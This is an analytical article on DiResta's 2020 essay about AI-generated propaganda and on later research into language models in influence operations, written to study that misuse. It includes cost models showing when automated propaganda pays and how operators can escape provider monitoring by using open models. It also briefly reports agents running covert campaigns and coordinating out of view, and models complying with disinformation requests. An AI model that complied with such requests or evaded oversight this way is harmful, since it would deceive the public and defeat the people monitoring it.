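# Renée DiResta's 2020 Essay "The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite"

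## What the essay says and how it was written

The Atlantic published Renée DiResta's essay *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* in September 2020, when she was a researcher at Stanford University. DiResta argues that programs that can write fluent text will end propagandists' dependence on human writers and eliminate the mistakes that let investigators catch them. She expects readers and internet companies to respond by looking at who is speaking, because the text alone will no longer show whether a real person wrote it. GPT-3, one such program, wrote parts of the essay.

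The essay (DiResta, 2020) circulates under two headlines. MediaWell, a site of the Social Science Research Council, lists it as *In the Future, Propaganda Will Be Computer-Generated*, dated 22 September 2020. That wording matches the web address of The Atlantic's own page, so it is probably a second headline from the magazine, not MediaWell's paraphrase. The journalism site Nieman Lab included the essay in its recommended reading under 21 September, so MediaWell's later date is most likely that of its own notice. The word "infinite" comes from the body of the essay, where DiResta asks readers to imagine propaganda whose sources are "untraceable" and whose supply is "essentially infinite".

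### The setting in 2020

DiResta was the technical research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, according to *Renée DiResta*, a short biography from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse information technology, particularly social media. In mid-2019 the US Senate's intelligence committee gave DiResta's team a dataset that Facebook had attributed to Russian military intelligence. Several of the essay's examples come from the team's investigation of that data.

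The team found an influence operation in the data. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a later report that DiResta co-wrote, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) define such operations as "covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience". The definition depends on concealment. Operators often publish through personas, which are invented people with a name, a photo and a history. An opinion piece in an influence operation may contain no false statement, because the deception can lie entirely in the byline. In that respect, the headline's word "disinformation" is too narrow for what DiResta describes.

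GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. When a user types a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look up whether a sentence is true. OpenAI, the company that developed GPT-3, described it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). According to the paper, the model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times more than any earlier model of its type. Filtered web pages from the archive Common Crawl made up 60 per cent of the training mix. A second collection of web pages supplied 22 per cent, two collections of books 8 per cent each, and English Wikipedia 3 per cent. The Common Crawl pages dated from 2016 to 2019, so a propagandist who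 wanted comment on the news of September 2020 would have had to put the facts into the prompt.

GPT-3's writing was good enough to pass a casual reading. Brown and colleagues asked people in the United States to judge whether news articles of about 200 words were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52 per cent of the time for GPT-3's articles, where guessing would give 50, and 86 per cent of the time for articles from a deliberately bad model. A second trial with articles of about 500 words also gave 52 per cent for GPT-3. Some signs of machine writing remained, including factual errors, repetition and odd phrasing. In the article that readers found easiest to spot, about the actor Joaquin Phoenix's tuxedo, a television host repeats "You can change your mind" three times in a row, yet only 61 per cent of judgements about it were correct.

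Those trials measured detection, which is whether someone can tell that a machine wrote a text. Discovery means noticing that accounts or outlets are fake or coordinated, regardless of who or what wrote their posts. An investigator with hundreds of posts from one network has far more evidence for this than a reader with one article. Attribution means establishing who is behind an operation. The essay conflates these three different tasks when it uses the word "untraceable".

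OpenAI (2020) did not let the public download GPT-3. From 11 June 2020 it ran a private beta in which selected users sent prompts over the internet and received text back. Developers had to apply, and the company reviewed each proposed product before it could go live. It promised to cut off anyone who used the service for spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI had worried about disinformation with GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, and thought misuse was hard to prevent once a model's files were public. It also considered products "especially susceptible to misuse" if they let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. DiResta mentions the restricted access but gives it little weight, since she expects hostile countries to develop copies "soon enough".

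### The argument

Reduced to its steps, with the conclusion last, the essay runs as follows.

1. Propaganda has needed human hands to write it, and this has limited its volume.
2. People who write in a hurry leave traces. They plagiarise, recycle their own phrases and steal profile photos, which gives investigators something to find.
3. Language models remove both the limit and the traces, in time even for operators far less skilled than the Russian state.
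4. As generated text spreads, people trust what they read, and whoever appears to be speaking, less than before.
5. Users and internet companies therefore stop judging posts one at a time, and the identity of the speaker becomes the main signal of legitimacy.

DiResta supports her claims about past campaigns with examples. To show that they depended on human labour, she cites paid commenters in China and an "opinion-rigging" ring in South Korea. To show that they left traces, she cites "Alice Donovan", a freelance journalist whom Russian military intelligence appears to have invented and whose articles included other people's work. She adds that researchers regularly see repeated phrasing across manipulative accounts. Goldstein and colleagues likewise report that campaigns are frequently discovered through copypasta, the same or nearly the same text on many accounts. Evidence of this kind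 is biased, however, because investigators can study only the operations they have found. If careful operators were already writing fresh text by hand and escaping notice, they would be missing from the sample.

The essay confidently predicts that advances in generated content "will eliminate those tells", but it names no operation that had already used synthetic text. Its closest example is PeaceData, a sham news site that belonged to the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll farm. Facebook had shut down the operation around the site earlier in September 2020, the month of the essay. The operators gave their invented authors computer-generated faces, so searching for stolen photos would not expose them. For the articles, they republished existing stories and hired American journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Some of those journalists later described the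 arrangement in interviews.

Supply here is best understood as the amount of distinct propaganda text an operator can produce for a given cost, regardless of how many people see it or change their minds because of it. DiResta concedes that very few articles from the Russian front organisation she studied reached a mass audience. Volume still matters to her because she also counts an operation as successful if a crowd of fake commenters convinces the public that most people hold some view, or if it leaves people cynical and confused about who is saying what. This broad definition of success allows her to argue that less expensive text will lead to less trust. It also makes her argument harder to refute, since confusion is difficult to measure and has many other causes.

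DiResta is more careful about trust. She writes "if, or when" about the coming flood of disinformation and says its effect on liberal democracies is unclear. She does think trust has begun to decline. Her evidence is that some supporters of Donald Trump had suggested the *Access Hollywood* tape, a genuine recording, was a digital fake, and that Twitter users regularly accuse each other of being bots. These are real observations, but they involve people claiming fakery to discredit a critic or an inconvenient recording, which they could do without a language model.

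DiResta forecasts the turn to identity throughout the essay. Her forecast assumes that software for detecting generated text will never get far enough ahead of the software that writes it. She describes an arms race between the two and expects users and companies to "give up" on assessing each tweet and article. If detection became cheap and reliable, platforms could keep judging posts individually and would have less reason to ask who was posting. She has reservations about the change, and calls requiring a verified identity as a condition of public speech "dystopian in its own way".

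DiResta gives no dates for these forecasts, only the phrases "someday soon", "in time" and "soon enough". Readers can therefore judge whether she was right about the direction of change, but not whether it came by a predicted date.

### GPT-3's part in the essay

GPT-3's words appear in three marked places. Near the middle, DiResta quotes its response to a prompt that asked for an opinion on the issues she was discussing. The response, which is milder than the rest of the essay, says that generated media seem unlikely for now to match traditional media at promoting political messages, though they will "muddle the waters". For the longer passage that follows, she gave the model a couple of paragraphs from an early draft, asked for 200 more words on the same subject and told it to be a little creative. She printed about 140 words of the result verbatim. The essay ends with GPT-3's words about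 learning how to trust. This closing quotation begins with a sentence from the longer passage, breaks off at an ellipsis and continues with new sentences, so it probably comes from the same output with a piece cut out.

DiResta supplied the subject and opening paragraphs for GPT-3's passages, set their length, decided what to print and what to cut, and placed each quotation where it would best support her argument. She also says that she gave GPT-3 prompts when she was stuck on how to express an idea, but she does not say whether any of its suggestions remain in the paragraphs under her own name.

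The longer passage has the weaknesses that Brown and colleagues had listed. It drifts for no evident reason from false news stories to virtual reality and internet-connected homes, and its last two sentences both say, in almost the same words, that people will find it "increasingly difficult to differentiate" human from generated content. It is still grammatical, on topic for most of its length and close enough to the draft's style that DiResta found the imitation "somewhat disconcerting". That may well be enough for an operator who wants filler for a fake news site or a few hundred comments that do not repeat each other.

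DiResta writes that GPT-3's output "tends to ramble a bit" and can turn somewhat nonsensical if it runs on too long. She makes light of this, remarking that people have the same problem, which is why students have teaching assistants and publications have editors. In the working method she describes, GPT-3 offers any number of "unique takes" and a person then polishes and posts them. How close supply can come to the title's "infinite" therefore depends on the usable rate, *p*, meaning the share of a model's outputs that an operator could post after at most a light edit. The smaller *p* is, the more rejects someone has to read for each text worth posting. The essay doesn't estimate *p*, and readers can't work it out, because DiResta does not report how many outputs she discarded.

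The GPT-3 passages don't test whether readers would be fooled, because DiResta labels them. They match her forecast but don't independently support it, since GPT-3 was continuing a draft that already made the case, and a program that predicts likely next words tends to continue the argument it is given. DiResta recognizes this and describes the machine as "mindlessly generating" thoughts that she had already had.

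### Other texts of the same year

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2020) had raised the same worry in January 2020, before GPT-3 was released. His essay *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse*, which also ran in The Atlantic, called artificial personas "the future of propaganda". Schneier doubted that they would tilt a debate towards one side but thought they could easily drown it out, which is close to what GPT-3 wrote for DiResta eight months later. By then she could point to a tool that selected users already had access to.

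DiResta had already written about generated text for WIRED in July. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Risks of Language Model Deepfakes to Democracy* quotes her prediction there that "The war between fakers and authenticators will continue in perpetuity." The Atlantic essay also describes an endless contest, and adds the prediction that users and platforms will tire of fighting it over every piece of text.

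In September 2020, The Guardian ran an op-ed headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Reporters soon began citing the piece, and Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021) used it to introduce GPT-3 to readers. The headline overstates what happened, since by DiResta's account the editors had GPT-3 write eight essays and then combined them into one. She cites this as an example of the polish-and-post method. It is a fair example, but producing one article took eight drafts and a newspaper's editing staff, so it does not show the infinite supply she predicts in her title.

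A study by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, came closer to the uses that DiResta feared. OpenAI had given Middlebury and other institutions early access to GPT-3. DiResta reports that the two researchers could prompt the model to write plausible pro-Nazi posts, reproduce the style of mass shooters' manifestos and answer questions like a follower of the QAnon conspiracy theory. They concluded, according to VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*, that such text could help to "radicalize individuals into violent far-right extremist ideologies". The samples show that GPT-3 could write this kind of text, but they cannot establish how it would affect readers.

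## Its reception and the Stanford Internet Observatory's later work on generative AI

The essay drew little immediate response beyond notices linking to it from editors in several fields, none of whom tested its argument. Nieman Lab picked out the lines in which DiResta counts "cynicism or confusion" among a propagandist's successes. The Election Law Blog reprinted, without comment, two paragraphs in which she describes paid commenters and careless Russian agents. The Social Science Research Council reprinted only the paragraph in which she calls generative text "the next frontier".

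The Information Professionals Association put an editor's note above its extract from *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite*. The editor had recently attended a seminar that simulated the run-up to a war, and reported that none of the invited experts "had a coherent response to the existence of AI generated memes". The note adds that the West is already under attack by people with the means to use such tools. That claim goes further than DiResta, who named no operation that had used generated text. A podcast also used the essay's title for an interview with her. Its listed topics include influencers and "Stop the Steal", the movement that disputed Donald Trump's election defeat, so by then the discussion had moved to falsehoods spread by real people.

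The sharpest objection came from a blog post. *The new literary AI* (8 October 2020) compares GPT-3 to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist and convinced some users that it understood them. The blogger found the long GPT-3 passage unimpressive and pointed out that the model still needed someone to prompt it. The blogger also expected slow or sloppy replies to keep giving bots away, because "One human stringer can only run so many bots at a time." The criticism of the prose has aged badly, since later models write far better. The point about replies has held up better, because better prose does not remove clues in how accounts behave, although software that answers without supervision weakens the argument that one person can run only so many bots.

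### DiResta's later remarks

DiResta returned to the subject in 2023 as a guest of the journalist Peter Bergen, saying in Audible's *You Should Worry About A.I., but Not for the Reason You Think* that "The supply of propaganda will soon be potentially infinite." Three years after the essay, she still placed the infinite supply in the near future, and she had added the qualifier "potentially". The essay's headline addresses only supply, but she also told Bergen that people do not believe propaganda just because there is a lot of it. They are most likely to believe a source they trust, she said, so fake accounts still have to build a relationship with their audience. The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 election illustrates her point. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, it occupied a team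 of 400 and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, yet researchers still debate what it achieved.

She also told Bergen a story that is missing from the essay. GPT-3 had once written her a closing paragraph that quoted an AI pioneer, a man with a Russian name who had supposedly worked at MIT in the 1960s. A web search found no such person. She knew how the program worked, but she still emailed a friend for help and spent about 45 minutes in MIT's online directories and archives, checking a paragraph that the model had written almost instantly. The episode is better evidence of GPT-3's plausibility than the passages she printed. She rejected the paragraph, but a propagandist who didn't mind an invented expert would have skipped the checking and used it, so the share of usable output depends on the operator's standards as well as on the model.

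DiResta's interest later shifted to propagandists who are real people. In Long Lead's *The machinery of modern propaganda*, she says the second half of her book covers "influencer-propagandists" in depth, including those who spread the false claim that Trump had won in 2020. Their prominence complicates the essay's forecast that identity would become a signal of legitimacy, because a well-known person can mislead an audience as easily as an invented one.

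### The 2021 workshop and the 2023 report

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of GPT-3's potential use in disinformation. Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova, who co-wrote the study, then worked with DiResta, Josh Goldstein, Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel on a joint project of CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. In October 2021 the project held a two-day workshop with 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning, including Alex Newhouse, whose experiments with GPT-3 DiResta had cited in her essay.

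Goldstein and colleagues published the resulting report in January 2023 and stressed that it did not represent a consensus of the participants. They also acknowledged possible bias because several of them worked for AI developers. OpenAI's involvement gave the project inside knowledge of the models, but it also meant a company selling the technology was helping to assess its dangers.

The report groups the likely changes using disinformation researcher Camille François's scheme, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and their content. Cheaper text should attract more actors and favour firms that run propaganda for hire. Behaviour should change because operators can produce more, test messages on one platform before using them on another, and use chatbots to argue with people individually. Content should improve most for operators who don't know their target's language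 or culture, and campaigns should become harder to spot once they stop repeating the same text.

Several demonstrations supported the forecast about actors. One researcher took a freely downloadable model, trained it further on posts from the anonymous forum 4chan, and posted more than 30,000 of its outputs there. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by the older GPT-2 to a public consultation in Idaho, and volunteers could not tell them from comments by people. In a larger experiment, researchers sent 7,132 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, with no distinguishable difference on others. These cases show that one person or a small team could already pass off machine text as public opinion, but not that propagandists were doing so or that the messages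 changed any policy.

The table sets the report beside the essay.

| Subject | Essay, 2020 | Report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Machines replace hired writers | Machines replace writers or work alongside them |
| Operators | In time, groups far less skilled than the Russian state | More groups of every kind, and firms for hire |
| Clues | Repeated phrasing disappears and sources become "untraceable" | Repeated text disappears and propaganda becomes "less discoverable" |
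| Forms | Posts, comments and articles | The same, plus one-to-one chatbots and messages tailored to the reader |
| Access to models | A brief obstacle, since hostile states will build copies | One of four stages at which to intervene |
| Remedy | Attention to who is speaking | Many partial measures, aimed at demand as well as supply |

Both texts also discuss the same Russian cases in the same order, from the plagiarised articles on military intelligence's front site to the freelancers the Internet Research Agency hired. The report's references include many of DiResta's other publications but not the essay. The essay anticipated much of the report, but there is no documented evidence that it influenced the report. The overlap most likely arose because DiResta co-wrote the report and had investigated some of these cases herself.

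The change from "untraceable" to "less discoverable" narrows the claim. The report predicts only that discovery will become harder, while the essay's word also rules out attribution, for which an investigator may have evidence besides the text. Goldstein and colleagues are similarly careful about adoption. They have high confidence that language models will be useful to influence operations but say that the exact form of that use is unclear.

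One open question in "Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" was when easy tools for generating text would reach the public. According to the report's table on the state of the technology in 2022, no free online tool could produce text of the best available quality at scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, a few weeks before the report came out.

### Where to intervene

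The report organizes countermeasures around the kill chain, a military term for the steps an attack must complete, any of which a defender can try to break. A propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that will believe it. Goldstein and colleagues discuss measures at each stage and judge them by technical feasibility, social feasibility, the risk of side effects and likely impact.

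At the first stage, developers could plant "radioactive data", training material with a hidden pattern that makes a model's output easier to recognise. Governments could also restrict the supply of advanced chips. Neither measure would stop a well-resourced state from building its own model. At the second stage, companies could tighten the rules on who may use their models. But marketing firms have legitimate reasons to want access, and some also run influence operations for political clients.

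There are more options at the distribution stage. One is proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to a real person. Another is a provenance standard, under which software attaches a signed record of origin to a file. Such a standard works poorly for text, because anyone can copy the words into a new file without the record.

The last stage concerns demand. People share misleading stories because they are entertaining or raise their standing in a group, and checking takes effort that may bring them no benefit. Media literacy lessons need no new technology, but teaching people that any account might be a bot gives them an excuse to dismiss whatever they dislike. The report cites an experiment by John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow in which teaching people about deepfakes made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. This is better evidence for the essay's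 forecast of declining trust than the accusations DiResta had collected in 2020, although the effect in the experiment came from the warning rather than from a flood of fakes.

The paper concludes that there are "no silver bullet solutions", since no measure did well on all four criteria. The test is demanding, since a remedy that was easy, acceptable, harmless and highly effective would probably already be in use. The scores are the authors' own judgements, because few of the measures had faced a real campaign. The paper recommends combining several measures and having AI companies and social media platforms share information, because a platform can rarely tell by itself which model wrote a post.

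The report includes a formula for when a language model saves a propagandist money, but it does not settle whether readers would find the model's output persuasive. Musser developed the formula further in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023).

### Testing whether the text persuades

In December 2021, two months after the workshop, a team from the Observatory, CSET and Stanford's political science department ran an experiment on that question (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*). They started with six real propaganda articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences with the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples. They kept three outputs per topic and rejected others only if they were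 too short or too long.

The final sample was 8,221 US adults. Each read articles on two topics, some from the original campaigns and some written by GPT-3, and said how much they agreed with each article's main claim. One claim was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Respondents gave their opinions on the other four topics without reading any articles, which provided the comparison.

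| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without the outputs that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and the best of three outputs | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unedited articles had most of the effect of the originals. A little human help, either discarding outputs or improving the prompt, narrowed the gap until it was no longer statistically significant. Two of the 18 unedited GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended claim, which implies that about 89 per cent of short articles with a supplied thesis would be usable. An operator with stricter standards would find fewer of them usable.

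The 52.7 per cent figure needs more caution than the others. The researchers used the respondents' answers to identify the best output for each topic. Picking the highest of three noisy scores inflates the average even when the articles are equally good, and a propagandist would need to test articles on an audience to make the same choice. All the figures also measure agreement in a survey that showed people the article. Many respondents probably knew little about Syrian medical supplies or Saudi money for a border wall, so a single article could change their views.

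Goldstein and colleagues suggest that their results may be a lower bound, because newer models write better. Research from 2025 supports this only in part. In *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared single political messages from 24 models and found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Their slight advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and keeping to the topic. That fits the GPT-3 experiment, where dropping the articles that missed the point closed just over half the gap.

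In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that a conversation changed opinions more than a fixed message did. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts by up to 27 per cent, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found more benefit from tailoring in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic personal details about its opponent, and about as persuasive as they were without those details.

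The 2023 report's two new forms are the one-to-one chatbot and the tailored message, and the evidence is stronger for the chatbot. However, participants in both studies had agreed to take part, whereas a covert operator would first have to get a stranger to keep talking.

### Fake salespeople, image spam and training data

The Observatory also studied uses of generative AI that the essay had not foreseen. In *This Salesperson Does Not Exist* (2022), Goldstein and DiResta examined LinkedIn profiles with computer-generated faces, which were used to send sales pitches for ordinary companies. PeaceData's Russian operators, by contrast, had used such faces to disguise propagandists.

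The same two researchers again found a financial motive in their 2024 study of Facebook, *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth*. They looked at 120 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Some pages sent their audiences to websites full of advertising, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. One generated image was among the most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with about 40 million views. The cheap and plentiful supply that DiResta had predicted did reach a mass audience, but as images with no political message.

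In December 2023, David Thiel, a technologist at the Observatory, identified more than 3,000 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B was a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. Outside organisations confirmed about a third of the suspected entries, and the publisher took the dataset offline. Thiel's finding concerned the material used to train models, rather than the uses of their output that DiResta's essay had discussed.

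### The closure of the programme

The Observatory became a political target because of its election work, not its research on AI. In autumn 2020 it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked false claims about voting. Stanford's *Society Needs to Adapt to a World of Widespread Disinformation* describes the coalition as working with technology platforms and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. DiResta said in the same interview that people now saw even a warning label on a presidential tweet as censorship. House Republicans led by Jim Jordan later investigated the partnership, and a conservative legal group sued. They alleged that it had helped the government suppress lawful speech, which the researchers denied.

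In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had already stepped down, and the university had not renewed DiResta's contract. Jordan celebrated the news as a victory for free speech. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the centre or giving in to outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue under new leadership. The team that had studied elections and influence operations did end. Outside pressure and expiring grants could both have contributed, since lawsuits and subpoenas cost money and can discourage donors, but the public statements do not establish which mattered more.

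DiResta moved to Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy as an associate research professor and has continued to work on the essay's subject. In October 2025 she took part in *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast discussion of leaked documents about a Chinese company's use of language models in influence operations.

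## Does cheap text mean unlimited propaganda?

Language models have made propaganda text much cheaper to produce, but the supply stays limited as long as operators want a person to read each post before publishing it. By late 2026, operators can increasingly skip that step, though a larger supply still does not guarantee a larger audience.

Supply is separate from distribution and persuasion. Supply is the amount of distinct text an operator can produce for a given cost, so a thousand accounts that post the same sentence have produced only one text. Distribution is getting the text in front of people, which takes accounts, websites and followers, and persuasion is any change in what those people think. An operator who posts a million different comments that nobody reads has a large supply but almost no distribution, and has persuaded no one.

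### How far labour was the limit

DiResta gives two examples of the scale of propaganda produced by hand. In China, members of the "50-cent party", named for their supposed pay per post, were writing an estimated 450 million comments a year by 2016. In South Korea, police said a ring led by a popular blogger had used 2,290 IDs to manipulate about 20,000 comments on 675 news articles over two days in January 2018.

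The Chinese figure matches the estimate of 448 million in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017). They extracted 43,757 posts from the leaked emails of one district's propaganda office and extrapolated to the rest of the country. Commenters were rumoured to earn 5 jiao, or about 8 US cents, per post, but King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone received this or any other fee per post. Government agencies had contributed 99.3 per cent of the posts. King and colleagues guess that commenting was part of the agency employees' normal duties, or at least helped them in performance reviews.

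They also looked for signs of automation and concluded that a person had written each post, which supports DiResta's claim that propaganda needed people to write it. But by the same figure, a large state could produce more than a million comments a day without a language model. A government whose salaried officials write its comments also has less reason to automate than a firm that pays writers.

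The South Korean case is weaker evidence that labour limits propaganda, because the ring already used a program alongside its human commenters to post and boost comments. The police figure may therefore include comments that the ring only promoted. The figure works out to fewer than nine comments per ID, so the operation needed many accounts as well as a lot of text.

### What a post costs

Micah Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* compares the cost of paying people to write posts with the cost of paying them to review a model's output. If *w* is a writer's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts they write in an hour, each post costs *w/L*. Musser used job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms to estimate wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The estimated cost per post ranges from $0.06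 to $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

These inputs are rough. One Russian operation expected 200 comments per shift. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that the Internet Research Agency's 400 staff published almost 1,000 pieces a week at their peak, or two or three per person, so the two figures can hardly describe the same kind of work. Musser also notes that $0.44 fits the "50 cent" rate, but the rumoured rate was 50 Chinese cents, worth about 8 US cents.

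Reviewing is faster than writing. Let *a* be the speed-up, so that a reviewer gets through *aL* outputs an hour, including the time spent on prompts. Each output then costs *w/(aL)* in wages plus *IC*, the cost of running the model. At a usable rate of *p*, the operator needs 1/*p* outputs on average for every post. The cost of a usable post is therefore:

(*w/(aL)* + *IC*) / *p*

The model saves money when this is less than *w/L*. Leaving out *IC*, which is small, and dividing both sides by *w/L* gives roughly 1/(*ap*) < 1, or *a* > 1/*p*. In the time it takes to write one post, a person must be able to review more outputs than it takes, on average, to find a usable one. Goldstein and colleagues give the same rule in their 2023 report. In their example, a model with just over 20 per cent usable output saves money if a person can review five outputs in the time it takes to write one post.

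The table applies the full formula with *w/L* = $0.44, *IC* = $0.01 and *a* = 5.

| Method | Cost per post | Cost of 10 million posts |
|---|---|---|
| People write every post | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| Model with review, *p* = 0.75 | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
| Model with review, *p* = 0.25 | $0.39 | $3.9 million |
| Model with review, *p* = 0.2 | $0.49 | $4.9 million |
| Model without review | $0.01 | $0.1 million |

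In this example, a language model breaks even when about 22 per cent of its outputs are usable. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of inputs and found an average break-even rate of 25 per cent, with most results between 12 and 51 per cent. Nearly all of that spread comes from *a*, which Musser had to take from studies of programmers using code-completion tools. Cheaper labour raises the break-even rate. If a human-written post really cost 8 cents, about a third of the outputs would have to be usable.

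At *p* = 0.75, reviewers' wages make up about 90 per cent of the $1.3 million cost, so free computing would save only about $130,000. Even if every output were usable, the cost would still be close to $1 million, because someone would have to read all 10 million posts. Writing them by hand at 15 posts an hour, the middle of Musser's range, would occupy about 333 people for a year. Reviewing the model's output at *p* = 0.75 would occupy about 89, which is a large saving but still leaves the operator with dozens of reviewers to pay.

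Dropping the review removes most of the remaining cost, but at *p* = 0.75 it also means publishing 2.5 million posts that a reviewer would have rejected. Musser points out that this may not matter to an operator who only wants to distract people. About 80 per cent of the leaked posts that King and colleagues studied were cheerleading, such as praise for the country's martyrs, and almost none argued with anyone. Such posts are easy for a model to write, so the best-documented mass producer of propaganda was publishing material well suited to full automation.

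### What has changed by late 2026

Musser's computing costs date from 2023, when GPT-4 cost $0.00006 per token (a word or piece of a word) and a post took about 40 tokens. Comparable text has since become much cheaper, but the table shows that this makes little difference while a person checks every post. It matters more that software agents can now draft a post, check it against instructions, revise it and publish it. If a person checked only one output in 20, the example's cost would fall to about 1.4 cents a post, and 10 million posts would need three or four reviewers for a year. Computing would then be the main expense, and it might rise because an agent that plans and revises uses far more tokens than the finished post contains.

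*IO Factory* (2026) describes AI agents that run an entire propaganda campaign on a simulated social platform, coordinating with each other out of public view. A real operator would still have to deal with platforms that close accounts. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of AI models based on real Russian, Chinese and Iranian state propaganda, says only that the newest models have "potentially started to remove" the old limits of cost and speed.

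AI companies can raise an operator's costs by watching for misuse and closing accounts. Musser assumes that after each detection the operator needs between half an hour and two hours of work to get back in. If no other model were available, a company that caught 4 per cent of outputs would wipe out the savings from a model with *p* = 0.75. But anyone can download an open model and run it privately, without monitoring. If an open model has a usable rate of 0.70, its posts cost 14 cents each in the example instead of 13. Monitoring could then add at most about $93,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts before the operator switched to the open model.

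Musser's own estimate is under $250,000 when the open model performs 90 per cent as well as the monitored one. Elsewhere the paper gives $740,000 for usable rates of 0.75 and 0.70, which is more than its formula seems to allow. On any of these figures, monitoring loses most of its deterrent effect once open models are good enough, as they are for short posts by late 2026.

DiResta expected hostile countries to build their own copies of GPT-3, but few had a financial reason to. Musser estimated that training a model from scratch for $4.6 million would be cheaper overall than adapting an open one for $600 only for a campaign of more than about 410 million posts, nearly a year's output from all of China's government commenters.

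### Trials and a real propaganda site

The usable rate depends on the task, as CSET researchers found when they tried GPT-3 on six propaganda tasks in 2021. GPT-3 did best at writing varied short messages on a set theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. Its medium-length stories became consistent only after further training. In the persuasion trial, the share of survey respondents who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages. GPT-3 wrote those messages but people selected them, so the result shows what a model and an editor could do together and is weak evidence about the effect of unedited posts.

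Later models needed less help. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute gave 13 models 2,200 requests for election disinformation, and most of the models broadly complied (*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*). For nearly every model released since 2022, readers failed to recognise the text as machine-written more than half the time. Refusals therefore did little to reduce the share of usable text.

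The best evidence from a working operation comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September they began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because some articles still contained notes from the model. One described the article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine".

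Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. The comparison excludes the two slow months just before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. They also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, based on a rise in a measure of topic diversity from 0.29 to 0.45. This measure captures how many topics each article mixes, so it is only indirect evidence about the site as a whole.

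To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. Ten of the articles came from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The 2.4-fold increase is weak evidence for Musser's model because the operators had previously copied articles, which costs almost nothing, rather than paying people to write them. Wack and colleagues don't know what the site spent and cannot rule out other changes inside the operation. More likely, output rose because the language model gave the operators more material to use. It could translate Russian reports and add the desired slant to mainstream ones, and it scored articles to help choose which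 to publish. The clearest gain was that the text was now distinct, so searching for a sentence from the site no longer led to the original article.

Most of these articles served to make DC Weekly look like a functioning newspaper, so that it could pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one story claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues describe the invented stories as "carefully crafted". The operation's reach came from a few such stories, which the other articles helped make believable.

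### Attention and accounts

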